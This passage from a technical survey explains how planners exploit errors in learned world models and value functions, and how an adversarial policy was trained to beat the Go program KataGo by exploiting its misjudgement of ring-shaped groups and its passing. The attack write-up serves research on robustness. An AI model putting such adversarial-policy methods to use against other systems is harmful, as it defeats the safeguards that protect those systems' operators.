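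In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. In each round, CEM samples 300 action sequences, keeps 30, and fits a distribution to them. The average of that distribution is its current plan. The standard setting runs 30 rounds and executes only the final plan. For 148 problems, Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan after every round, each time from the same starting position. They also recorded each plan's *true cost*, which is the same distance measured from the image the agent actually reached.

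With DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the standard 30 rounds, while the true cost rose after round 11. In one example, the model predicts that the final plan takes the agent to the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

To see what CEM was selecting, the researchers executed 50 of a round's candidate sequences. At round 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so most of a candidate's apparent advantage was model error. This is the selection effect derived in the previous section for a list of estimates.

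Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal and it fails when executed. The name comes from image recognition, where a small optimized change to a picture can make a classifier confidently give the wrong label. They summarize a planner's tendency to end in such plans as its *adversarial rate*:

$$\text{adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some round}}.$$

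On Wall, CEM had a working plan after at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%.

Luck may account for part of this rate. No single round solved more than about 83 problems, so some of the 122 must have gone back and forth between success and failure. A plan that barely reaches the goal in one round may narrowly miss it in the next, and the formula counts that as a loss. But luck doesn't explain why 25 fewer problems had a working plan after round 30 than after round 11, or why the true cost rose.

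The researchers tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner similar to CEM that weights all its samples by their scores instead of keeping only the best. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. DINO-WM with CEM had one of the highest rates on Wall but a rate of zero on two other tasks, so a low rate on one task doesn't show that the rate will be low on another.

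### Bad plans with realistic predictions

An agent could avoid adversarial plans if some feature of the prediction identified them. Tian and colleagues looked for such a feature by taking problems that CEM had solved after some round and trying to distinguish later plans that still worked from those that had become adversarial.

The measure of success was the *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the most similar training image did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other measures of unfamiliarity reached 0.56 and 0.63.

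These scores fail because the planner kept the action sequences whose predicted ending looked most like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image from the same environment. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Wall all but one did.

The actions themselves were slightly more informative. On Wall, many adversarial plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and the share of such actions identified adversarial plans with an AUROC of 0.63. Limiting every action to the training range raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, the same limit left the adversarial rate unchanged at 16%. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes how a planner can lower its predicted cost by leaving the range of actions and predicted states in the training data. The Cube plans show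 that the model can also mispredict the result of a sequence in which nearly every action is within the training range.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found a similar problem on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors and moves objects. They tested how well the planner's cost separated successful plans from failed ones. The AUROC was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the image the robot actually reached, but only 0.54 when they used the model's prediction of that image. So the cost is a sound measure of distance to the goal, and the error lies in the prediction. Two models trained on data from real robots showed the same pattern in a simulated kitchen, where the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.55 for one and from 0.97 to 0.38 for the other.

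### Wrong labels in the training data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released data. Each training example contains an image and a record of the agent's position. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the position records it moves only one. The model learned both rules, so its predicted positions change only half as much as the agent's real position. CEM exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large.

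The model's held-out error looked normal. This is expected when the test data contain the same mistake as the training data, because a model that reproduces the wrong labels then scores well.

The researchers confirmed the cause by correcting the labels and training the model a little further. CEM's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Extra training on the original labels made almost no difference. On a sample of 50 problems, the success rate was 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with the corrected ones.

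This explains Wall with DINO-WM, nearly the worst of the thirteen cases, but the study reports no comparable mistake for Cube or Reacher. Lowering the held-out error didn't help on TwoRoom, another navigation task. The researchers recalculated some averages stored in the LeWM network, which cut its held-out loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. That increase is small and could be chance.

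### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A prediction can look realistic and still be inconsistent with the actions that supposedly produce it. For example, a plan may tell the agent to take five large steps to the right while the predicted images show it moving only slightly to the right. Tian and colleagues propose a repair, the *round-trip check*, that uses this inconsistency.

They train a small network on recorded data to infer, from two successive latent states, which actions led from one to the other. During planning, the transition model predicts the states that a candidate plan would pass through. The small network infers the actions from those states, and the planner compares them with the actions in the plan. The average squared difference is the plan's residual, r. The planner then ranks plans by

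$$\tilde c = \hat c + \lambda r,$$

where ĉ is the predicted cost and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a residual of 0.8, while a good plan has a cost of 0.3 and a residual of 0.2. Without the check, the planner picks the adversarial plan. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.5 and 0.4, so it picks the good one. The check works whenever the weighted difference in residuals is larger than the model's mistaken preference. It doesn't have to recognize an adversarial plan in isolation, only to change the order of the candidates for one problem.

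These models predict one latent state for every five actions, and many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place. For example, going left and then up ends where going up and then left does. The network can therefore recover only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in the sums, but one trained to recover single actions did no better than guessing their average. A penalty on single actions raised success on Wall to 0.64, while a penalty on the sums raised it to 0.76.

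The table gives the results for all thirteen combinations. On PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and on PointMaze it moves through a maze.

| Adversarial rate | Task | Planner and model | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
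| 32% | Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | Cube | CEM with LeWM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 14% | Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 8% | PushT | CEM with LeWM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
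| 0% | PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and five of the gains were statistically significant. In the six combinations with a low rate, it produced no significant gain, and success was lower in five. A developer would therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check, and the researchers suggest using about 50 separate problems to measure it.

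On Wall, the check cut the adversarial rate to 10% without label corrections and added only 0.2% to planning time. A larger search did not have the same effect. CEM's success rate was 0.45 with three times as many candidates and 0.56 when it stopped at the best round.

A longer search may make the check less effective. When the researchers doubled the search to 60 rounds, success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The small network is also a learned model with errors, so a long enough search may find plans that satisfy both networks and still fail. The evidence is mixed, because success on Cube rose slightly with the longer search.

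### Good plans that the search misses

A planner can also fail when its model is right, because it never samples a good plan. To separate these failures from exploitation, Jia and colleagues computed the planner's predicted cost for a plan known to work. They call the failure a *search failure* if that plan has a lower predicted cost than every plan CEM tried, and a *scoring failure* if one of CEM's bad plans has a lower cost.

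On PushT, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 were search failures. On Metaworld, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. Searching four times as many candidates raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43.

Their result for Wall complicates Tian's account. Nineteen of the 25 failures were search failures, because a simple scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best candidate. Yet whenever Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier working one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

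Both results can be true. CEM may leave a working plan for an adversarial one that the model rates higher, then sample only near that plan and miss a path through the door that the model rates higher still. In that case, the decline on Wall comes partly from CEM's narrowing search and partly from the model's error. The two teams also used different problems and possibly different trained copies of the model, so their counts can't be combined.

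The best evidence that the model's error causes scoring failures comes from an experiment in which Jia and colleagues kept the PushT task and the planner the same and reduced only the precision of the model's stored parameters. For DINO-WM, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% with 6-bit numbers and 100% with 3-bit numbers. JEPA-WM was less sensitive to rounding, but its share also reached 100% at 3 bits.

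Most of these failures were mild. On Metaworld, a trial counted as a success only if both the object and the robot's hand ended within 5 centimetres of their targets. In 35 of DINO-WM's 67 failures, the object reached its target and only the hand missed.

### Scoring a step that the agent never reaches

A usable model can also look worse than it is if the planner scores plans poorly. For example, an agent might plan ten steps, carry out three, and plan again. If the planner scores only the predicted state at step ten, it judges each plan by a state that the agent won't reach before replanning. It may choose a plan in which the agent stands still for three steps and then hurries to the goal. When the agent replans after those three steps, the new plan can delay the movement again.

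*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, 2026 workshop paper) studied this mismatch in models of the LeWM type. Scoring the state at the last step the agent would actually carry out restored good performance on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing a cost over all the steps, instead of scoring only one, largely restored it on a wider set of standard tasks. The model had been usable from the start, so retraining it would not have fixed the scoring that caused the poor results.

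Some failures remained even with better timing. In a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. The best planner that scored plans with a single number in latent space succeeded 26.5% of the time. Splitting the route into intermediate targets and using a local controller to reach each one raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Distance to the goal is a misleading score whenever the agent must first move away from the goal, even if every prediction is accurate.

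### Short plans and frequent replanning

Some planners hardly exploit errors in their models. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation on a task where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. They tested three trained agents for ten episodes each and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns. They suggest that the plans were short enough for errors to stay small, and that replanning at every step corrected some of the remaining errors.

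Their planner also searches much less than CEM. A trained policy proposes five action sequences, and the planner improves each one once by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the actions most increase the predicted return. This takes 75 model predictions per decision, while an earlier CEM agent on the same tasks used 120,000. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that gradient planning can drive a model into unfamiliar states, where errors compound. But five sequences close to a trained policy's usual behavior give the planner few chances to find a plan whose return the model badly overestimates. When Spieler and Behnke used longer plans or more rounds of improvement, performance fell on some tasks, and they name an inaccurate model as a possible reason.

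The finding is evidence against the idea that planners always exploit learned models. It may not apply to other tasks, because the researchers note that models of those tasks may be less accurate. An average over 30 episodes could also hide a large gap in a rare situation.

Replanning had mixed results in Tian's experiments. On Wall, CEM succeeded in 88% of episodes when the agent could make a second plan, almost the same as the 89% with the round-trip check. However, the standard replanning procedure for this task stops each search after ten rounds, so it avoids most of the decline that longer searches cause. On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success rate only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

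The 88% figure also includes problems the agent solved only after its first plan failed. CEM's first plan solved only 54% of the problems, and many of the other successes needed a second attempt. The agent on Wall can try again because it loses nothing by ending up in the wrong room, but a delivery robot whose first plan takes it into a canal can't.

### Failure rates outside the simulator

The adversarial rates in these studies can't be used as estimates for a robot in service. Researchers choose tasks on which failures are common enough to count, and a planner that fails on most of its problems would never pass an ordinary trial. The same experiment could easily miss a rare error. If an error ruined one plan in 10,000, a test with 148 problems would have about a 1.5% chance of including a ruined plan.

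These experiments come closest to measuring the middle factor in the formula for failure probability, the chance that the agent chooses a wrong action when the trigger is present. On Wall the trigger is always present, because the model misjudges the effect of every action. The experiments don't measure how often a rare trigger would occur in use. They also don't measure how often a wrong action would cause serious harm, because the worst outcome is a dropped cube or an agent in the wrong room.

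The model's error in the ball-in-cup task is closer to a hidden danger, because it appears only at the moment of contact and only for certain actions. But the ball has to touch the cup in every successful episode, so the planner had frequent chances to find the error. A delivery robot's model could contain an equally narrow error about a situation the robot encounters once a year.

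## Experiments with learned value functions

Most planners in the previous section scored a plan by how close its predicted final state was to an image of the goal. Agents such as TD-MPC2 instead rely on a value function, which is trained partly on its own estimates. An error in the estimated value of one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it.

### How overestimation starts and spreads

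Nobody can record the full future return of every action, so developers train value functions with a shortcut. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. In *Q-learning*, the classic method, the training target for Q(s, a) is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The reward is real, but the rest of the target is the value function's own estimate for the best next action.

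Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the maximum pushes this target upwards. Let n actions in s′ be equally good, and let each estimate be wrong by a random amount between −ε and +ε. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate exceeds the truth by

$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the inflated number now becomes training data.

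The excess becomes part of the estimate for s, which is then used to compute the targets for the states before s, where taking another maximum adds more. If every state along a long path adds c, the total excess approaches γc/(1−γ). For c = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, that is about 20, in a task where the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

An equal excess everywhere would do no harm, but an uneven excess can make the agent rank a worse option above a better one. Entering the goal is worth 1, and being one step away should be worth γ. The excess raises the second estimate to γ(1 + c), which is 1.08 when γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, so the agent prefers standing next to the goal to entering it. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, in an unfavourable case with five actions and a path of 60 steps, learning fails unless ε is below 0.0094.

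They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. With their best method, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. One type of network produced values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

The overestimation is largest when many actions are about equally good, as in steering a robot. Thrun and Schwartz expected less of it in board games, where few moves are good, though value functions for Go can be wrong in other ways.

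In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed choosing the next action with one set of value estimates and rating it with another, so that an overestimate in the first set doesn't inflate the rating. This method sometimes underestimates values instead. *Maxmin Q-learning* keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. Neither method has eliminated overestimation, which *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes as pervasive.

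### Overrated actions that the planner never takes

Trial and error usually corrects an overrated action. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that a planner can block this correction.

TD-MPC2 has a policy network as well as a planner. The planner chooses the agent's actions, but searching again for every training target would be too slow, so the policy network supplies the next action there:

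$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

Suppose the delivery robot's planner always crosses the canal by the bridge, while its policy network would turn onto the towpath. Each training target then includes a value estimate for the towpath, which the robot has never tried. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier points on the route, and the robot never collects the data that would correct it.

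Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 controls and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task. On the tasks with many controls, the error did not shrink towards zero during training.

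A toy example shows how such an error can stay hidden. The agent moves through six states, two of which are final, and its value function is wrong about the final states. From the left-hand start, the planner always takes the best route and earns 10. It never visits the other final state, so it never corrects the estimate there. Starting on the right triggers a failure, because the same error then leads the agent to the worse final state. No number of tests from the left would reveal this failure.

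Lin and colleagues train the policy network to stay close to actions that the planner has taken, so the targets contain fewer untried actions. This change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on the humanoid tasks. On seven other tasks with many controls, the average gain was slight.

### When a perfect model doesn't help

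Chang and colleagues asked why search helps some agents and harms others. They began with a case in which the planner fails even though its model and value function are both perfect.

The agent has to move along a chain of states. At each step, one of ten actions moves it forward, and the other nine drop it into a state that it can never leave and that earns nothing. The planner samples m random sequences of n actions and picks the best. With A actions to choose from, the chance that at least one sequence stays on the chain is

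$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

For 1,000 samples this is 0.63 at three steps and about 1 in 10 million at ten steps.

The planner fails here because it never samples a good plan, as in the search failures of the previous section. The model's predictions are all correct, so a better model would not help. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would solve the task. Planners like TD-MPC2's reduce the problem by looking only three steps ahead and taking some candidate plans from the policy network.

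### The same planner in two agents

MR.Q and TD-MPC2 have similar networks and training, but MR.Q normally acts without search. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. They compared the results on 17 standard tasks with simulated bodies, 12 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 5 from Gym.

Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 of them but lowered it on four of the five Gym tasks.

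The accuracy of the models doesn't explain the difference. MR.Q predicted the next three latent states more accurately than TD-MPC2 on 13 tasks. Prediction errors are hard to compare between networks, so the researchers gave both agents the same type of final layer to put the errors on one scale. They also measured the error in a plan's predicted return, which the planner uses, and MR.Q's was lower on 11 tasks. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, that error was about 4 for MR.Q and 41 for TD-MPC2. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score on that task by 757 points, on a scale of 1,000, and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

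Chang and colleagues attribute the harm from search to the mismatch that Lin's team described, in which the planner gathers the data and the policy network supplies the targets. They compared the value function with the return of the full agent, including the planner, whereas Lin's team had compared it with the return of the policy network. Adding search to MR.Q produced overestimation on nearly every task, with the least on Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was high on the five tasks where search had hurt its performance.

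That pattern alone doesn't prove that overestimation lowered the scores. If an agent's true return drops for some other reason, an unchanged estimate becomes an overestimate. Reducing the overestimation and checking whether the scores recover gives better evidence.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

For this test, Chang and colleagues built MRS.Q, which is MR.Q with search, ten value functions and a few minor changes of settings. Its training target uses the lowest of the ten estimates:

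$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

The planner also uses the lowest estimate when it scores the end of a plan. Suppose ten estimates for a familiar place run from 48 to 52 and average 50, while those for an unfamiliar place run from 30 to 75 and average 55. A planner that used the average would go to the unfamiliar place, but this one compares the lowest estimates, 48 and 30, and goes to the familiar place.

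The researchers tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks, training ten copies of each agent for a million steps. The table gives average scores. Gym scores are scaled so that TD3, an older algorithm, would score 1, and the others are points divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a collection of tasks for a humanoid robot, which has far more joints to control when hands are added.

| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench | HumanoidBench with hands |
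|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)², the remedy of Lin and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding a planner to MR.Q had lowered its score on Gym. MRS.Q recovered that loss and considerably reduced the overestimation. It scored highest on Gym and on humanoids with and without hands, but only its lead on humanoids with hands is large. Its confidence interval overlaps with MR.Q's on Gym and with TD-MPC2's on humanoids without hands. On the Control Suite, it scored slightly below MR.Q without search. Search also slowed training, which on one task took 53 hours for MRS.Q and 10 for MR.Q.

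The researchers then tested parts of the remedy separately. When MRS.Q used two value functions instead of ten, its score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on humanoids with hands, but only 0.04 on the Control Suite. When it kept all ten but the planner used their average, its score fell by 0.33 on Gym. These drops are the best signs that overestimation itself did damage, because little else changed.

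Overestimation can't fully explain TD-MPC2's lower score, though. When Chang and colleagues had TD-MPC2 use the minimum of ten value functions, its Gym score rose by only 0.07, to about 0.48, and the confidence interval for the change included zero. MRS.Q scored 1.54 with the same search procedure.

Caution can also lower performance. Spieler and Behnke penalized plans on which TD-MPC2's value functions disagreed, and the agent's average score fell in all three collections of tasks they tried. The largest drop, on HumanoidBench, came mostly from one reaching task. They added the penalty only after training, whereas MRS.Q also applies caution during training. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cautious value estimates generally helped an agent trained entirely on recorded data, especially with short plans.

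Taking the minimum of the ten estimates can help only if at least one of them is low enough. Ten networks that learned from the same trips may all overestimate the value of the towpath.

### A value function that was far too low

Value functions can also fail in the opposite direction. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2026) studied model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy mostly on experience generated by a model. In their version, the model predicts a single step from each recorded state, and these predictions make up 95% of the training data.

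On Gym tasks, MBPO matched or outperformed SAC, the model-free method it builds on. But on seven of fifteen Control Suite tasks, it never did better than a random policy. Both collections use the same physics engine and contain similar bodies.

The model predicted the change in state and the reward as one list of numbers, and training minimized the total error over the list. On the failing tasks, the numbers had such different scales that the reward error contributed very little to the total, and the model learned to predict rewards near zero. The value function was trained on these false rewards, so its estimates were far too low and gave the policy no useful signal for improvement.

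Putting all the numbers on one scale removed the reward error on a task where a humanoid has to stand, and the agent began to learn, but it still did worse than SAC. The model also predicted the *change* in state, which made its predictions unreliable even though its one-step error looked low. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had it predict the next state instead. On the seven tasks, either fix alone left returns low, but the two together beat SAC on five. The other two tasks involve a one-legged hopper. Removing the hopper's contact sensor, whose signal jumps abruptly, brought the agent level with SAC on one of them.

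Neither fault had shown up in Gym, and many researchers built new methods on MBPO's success there. The failures were easy to see once someone ran the right tasks, because they happened consistently. An error with a rare trigger would be much harder to expose by adding tasks.

### Transition error or value error?

Chang and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than improving the model. But the previous section gave evidence for improving the model, since correcting its labels on the Wall task doubled the success rate. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) also warns that scoring more candidates makes the planner more likely to choose one that the model overrates, especially when the actions are rare in the training data. Simulating each candidate several times reduces random noise in its score but does not remove systematic error. *Closing the Train-Test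 Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* therefore retrains the model on corrected versions of the planner's own trajectories.

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different agents. The planner on Wall has no learned value function that could be wrong, while TD-MPC2 relies on one for everything after the third step. MBPO doesn't clearly support either side, because the model's false rewards made its value function wrong.

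Mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. A bound that Lin and colleagues build on limits how far an agent planning H steps ahead can fall short of the best possible return:

$$J^*-J_H \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C+\frac{\varepsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\xi\right].$$

Here C grows with the transition model's worst error, $\varepsilon_p$ is the loss from imperfect search, and ξ is the value function's worst error. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the highest possible return is 100. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, C is about 2.9. If the value function is wrong by 1 point, its term is about 0.97. The bound multiplies both terms by 67, so together they allow a loss of more than 260 points, well above the highest possible return. The bound therefore allows either error to cause a severe loss, but doesn't show which one did.

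In a simulator, a developer can find out whether the transition model or the value function caused a bad plan by replacing one at a time. Rerunning the planner with the simulator as its model, as Lutter's team did, removes all transition error. If the planner still chooses the bad plan, the value function is the remaining possible cause, provided that the search also considered a better plan. To check the value function, the developer can reset the simulator to the state at the end of each plan, let the agent continue from there several times, and average the returns. Chang and colleagues obtained their true values in much the same way, using 100 runs from each state. Checking every candidate would take far too long, but checking the chosen plan and a few rejected ones may be enough. The developer should also try both replacements together, since MBPO had two faults that had to be repaired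 at the same time.

A simpler check compares the predicted return with the return received. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) made this comparison for several planners that shared the same models. With ten-step plans, the predicted return was too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for every planner. A planner that exploited the model much more than the others should have had a noticeably larger gap. The nearly equal gaps suggest a consistent bias in the value function, which was deliberately trained to predict values above the average.

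Records of an agent's own behavior may not show how much reward it loses because of errors in its model. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this with an agent that can choose between two actions. Its model predicts no reward for either, so it always takes the first, which in fact earns nothing. The agent's plans and results would be the same whether the second action never succeeded, succeeded half the time or always succeeded. Only trying the second action, or using a correct simulator, could reveal the loss.

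### What average scores leave out

The studies by Lin, Chang and Barkley compare average returns. They don't count rare disasters, and their methods would seldom find one. Chang and colleagues measured value errors at 50 states sampled along each trained agent's path, and calculated scores by averaging ten episodes for each of ten trained copies. Samples this small would almost certainly miss a state or trigger that occurs once in 10,000 steps or episodes.

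Training also does little to correct errors in rare states, because states that are rare in the data have little influence on what the value function learns. If the delivery robot's value function greatly overrates the towpath during a flood, the robot could still outscore every rival in an ordinary trial, but its planner would choose the towpath when a flood came.

The remedies may also reduce such errors, since the value function is least reliable for untried actions. But an agent's average score can rise because it falls over less often, even if its estimate for the flooded towpath is as wrong as before.

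## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

To find out whether a bad plan comes from the transition model or the value function, a robot's developer has to replace one of them with something known to be correct. In a Go program, the transition model is already correct because it is the exact rules of the game. If the program loses from a winning position, it must have learned something wrong about positions or moves, and its search must have been too short to correct the mistake.

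KataGo, a leading Go program that anyone can download, uses one neural network both to estimate the chance of winning (its value function) and to suggest moves for its tree search to try. It learned to do both by playing against itself. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move.

The rules of Go don't determine how the opponent will reply, so KataGo's search uses the replies its own network suggests. This should also work against a weak opponent, because a move that wins against the best replies also wins against poor ones. If KataGo loses to a weak player, it has misjudged the position.

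### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used the move that KataGo's network would suggest. This required the ability to run KataGo's network, but the attacker had no access to the network's parameters and could make only legal moves.

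An untrained attacker would lose almost every game to a strong opponent, which makes learning difficult. The researchers therefore trained the attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version each time it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

Their first attacker exploited the way a game ends. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, the game ends when both players pass, and a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker took one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed, then the attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it stopped working when KataGo searched with about 32 visits. The researchers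 blocked it with a hand-written rule against early passing.

They then repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker exploited a more serious fault. It took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip, or 14% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. It played about 1 million training games, while KataGo had played 57 million. These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

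| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The 72% win rate is imprecise, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

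The attacker is a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a particular mistake.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. In the attack, the attacker captures a *cyclic group*, which is a group that forms a closed ring.

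Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimated winning chance passed 90% before move 10. From move 20, the attacker built a small, apparently lost group in one quarter of the board, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought even someone with only a few months' experience might have found that move, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring.

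In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The drop in the estimate therefore usually came too late to serve as a warning.

To check that the ring was the trigger, Wang and colleagues broke the ring in several positions by moving or recolouring one or two stones. This didn't affect the best next move or the fate of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network may count the same liberties several times, because it passes information about liberties from point to point and in a ring that information can return to where it started. The network might then rate a ring with four liberties as safe as one with twelve. The researchers located parts of the network that respond strongly to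 rings, but they didn't establish that the fault starts there.

### Other programs and a human player

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

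Pelrine learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the KGS server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move each. *Human games*, a page of the project's website, lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

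If a person can learn a strategy from examples and use it against several programs, the programs must misjudge a broad class of positions, not just those in one exact sequence of moves.

### Why years of play left the fault in place

KataGo appeared in 2019 and professionals have used it to study the game, but rings are rare in normal play. A commenter who appears to be KataGo's developer, replying to a forum post about the attack called *Go has been un-solved*, estimates that a simple way of counting liberties works in more than 99.9% of cases. He adds that a notable ring comes up in top professional play only once every few years. A network therefore gains very little in training from learning a more complicated rule that also works for rings.

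Rarity may not be the whole explanation. If one game in 1,000 contained a ring, KataGo's training would have included about 57,000 such games. But in self-play, both sides use the same network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the result appears to confirm the wrong estimate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also names self-play as a likely cause, because an opponent with identical judgement may discourage exploration.

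Rating games have the same weakness, since KataGo's rivals also misjudge rings of stones. Even a rival without the fault would have been unlikely to reveal it. If the fault made KataGo lose one extra game in every 2,000 against an equal opponent, its rating would drop by about a third of a point on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.

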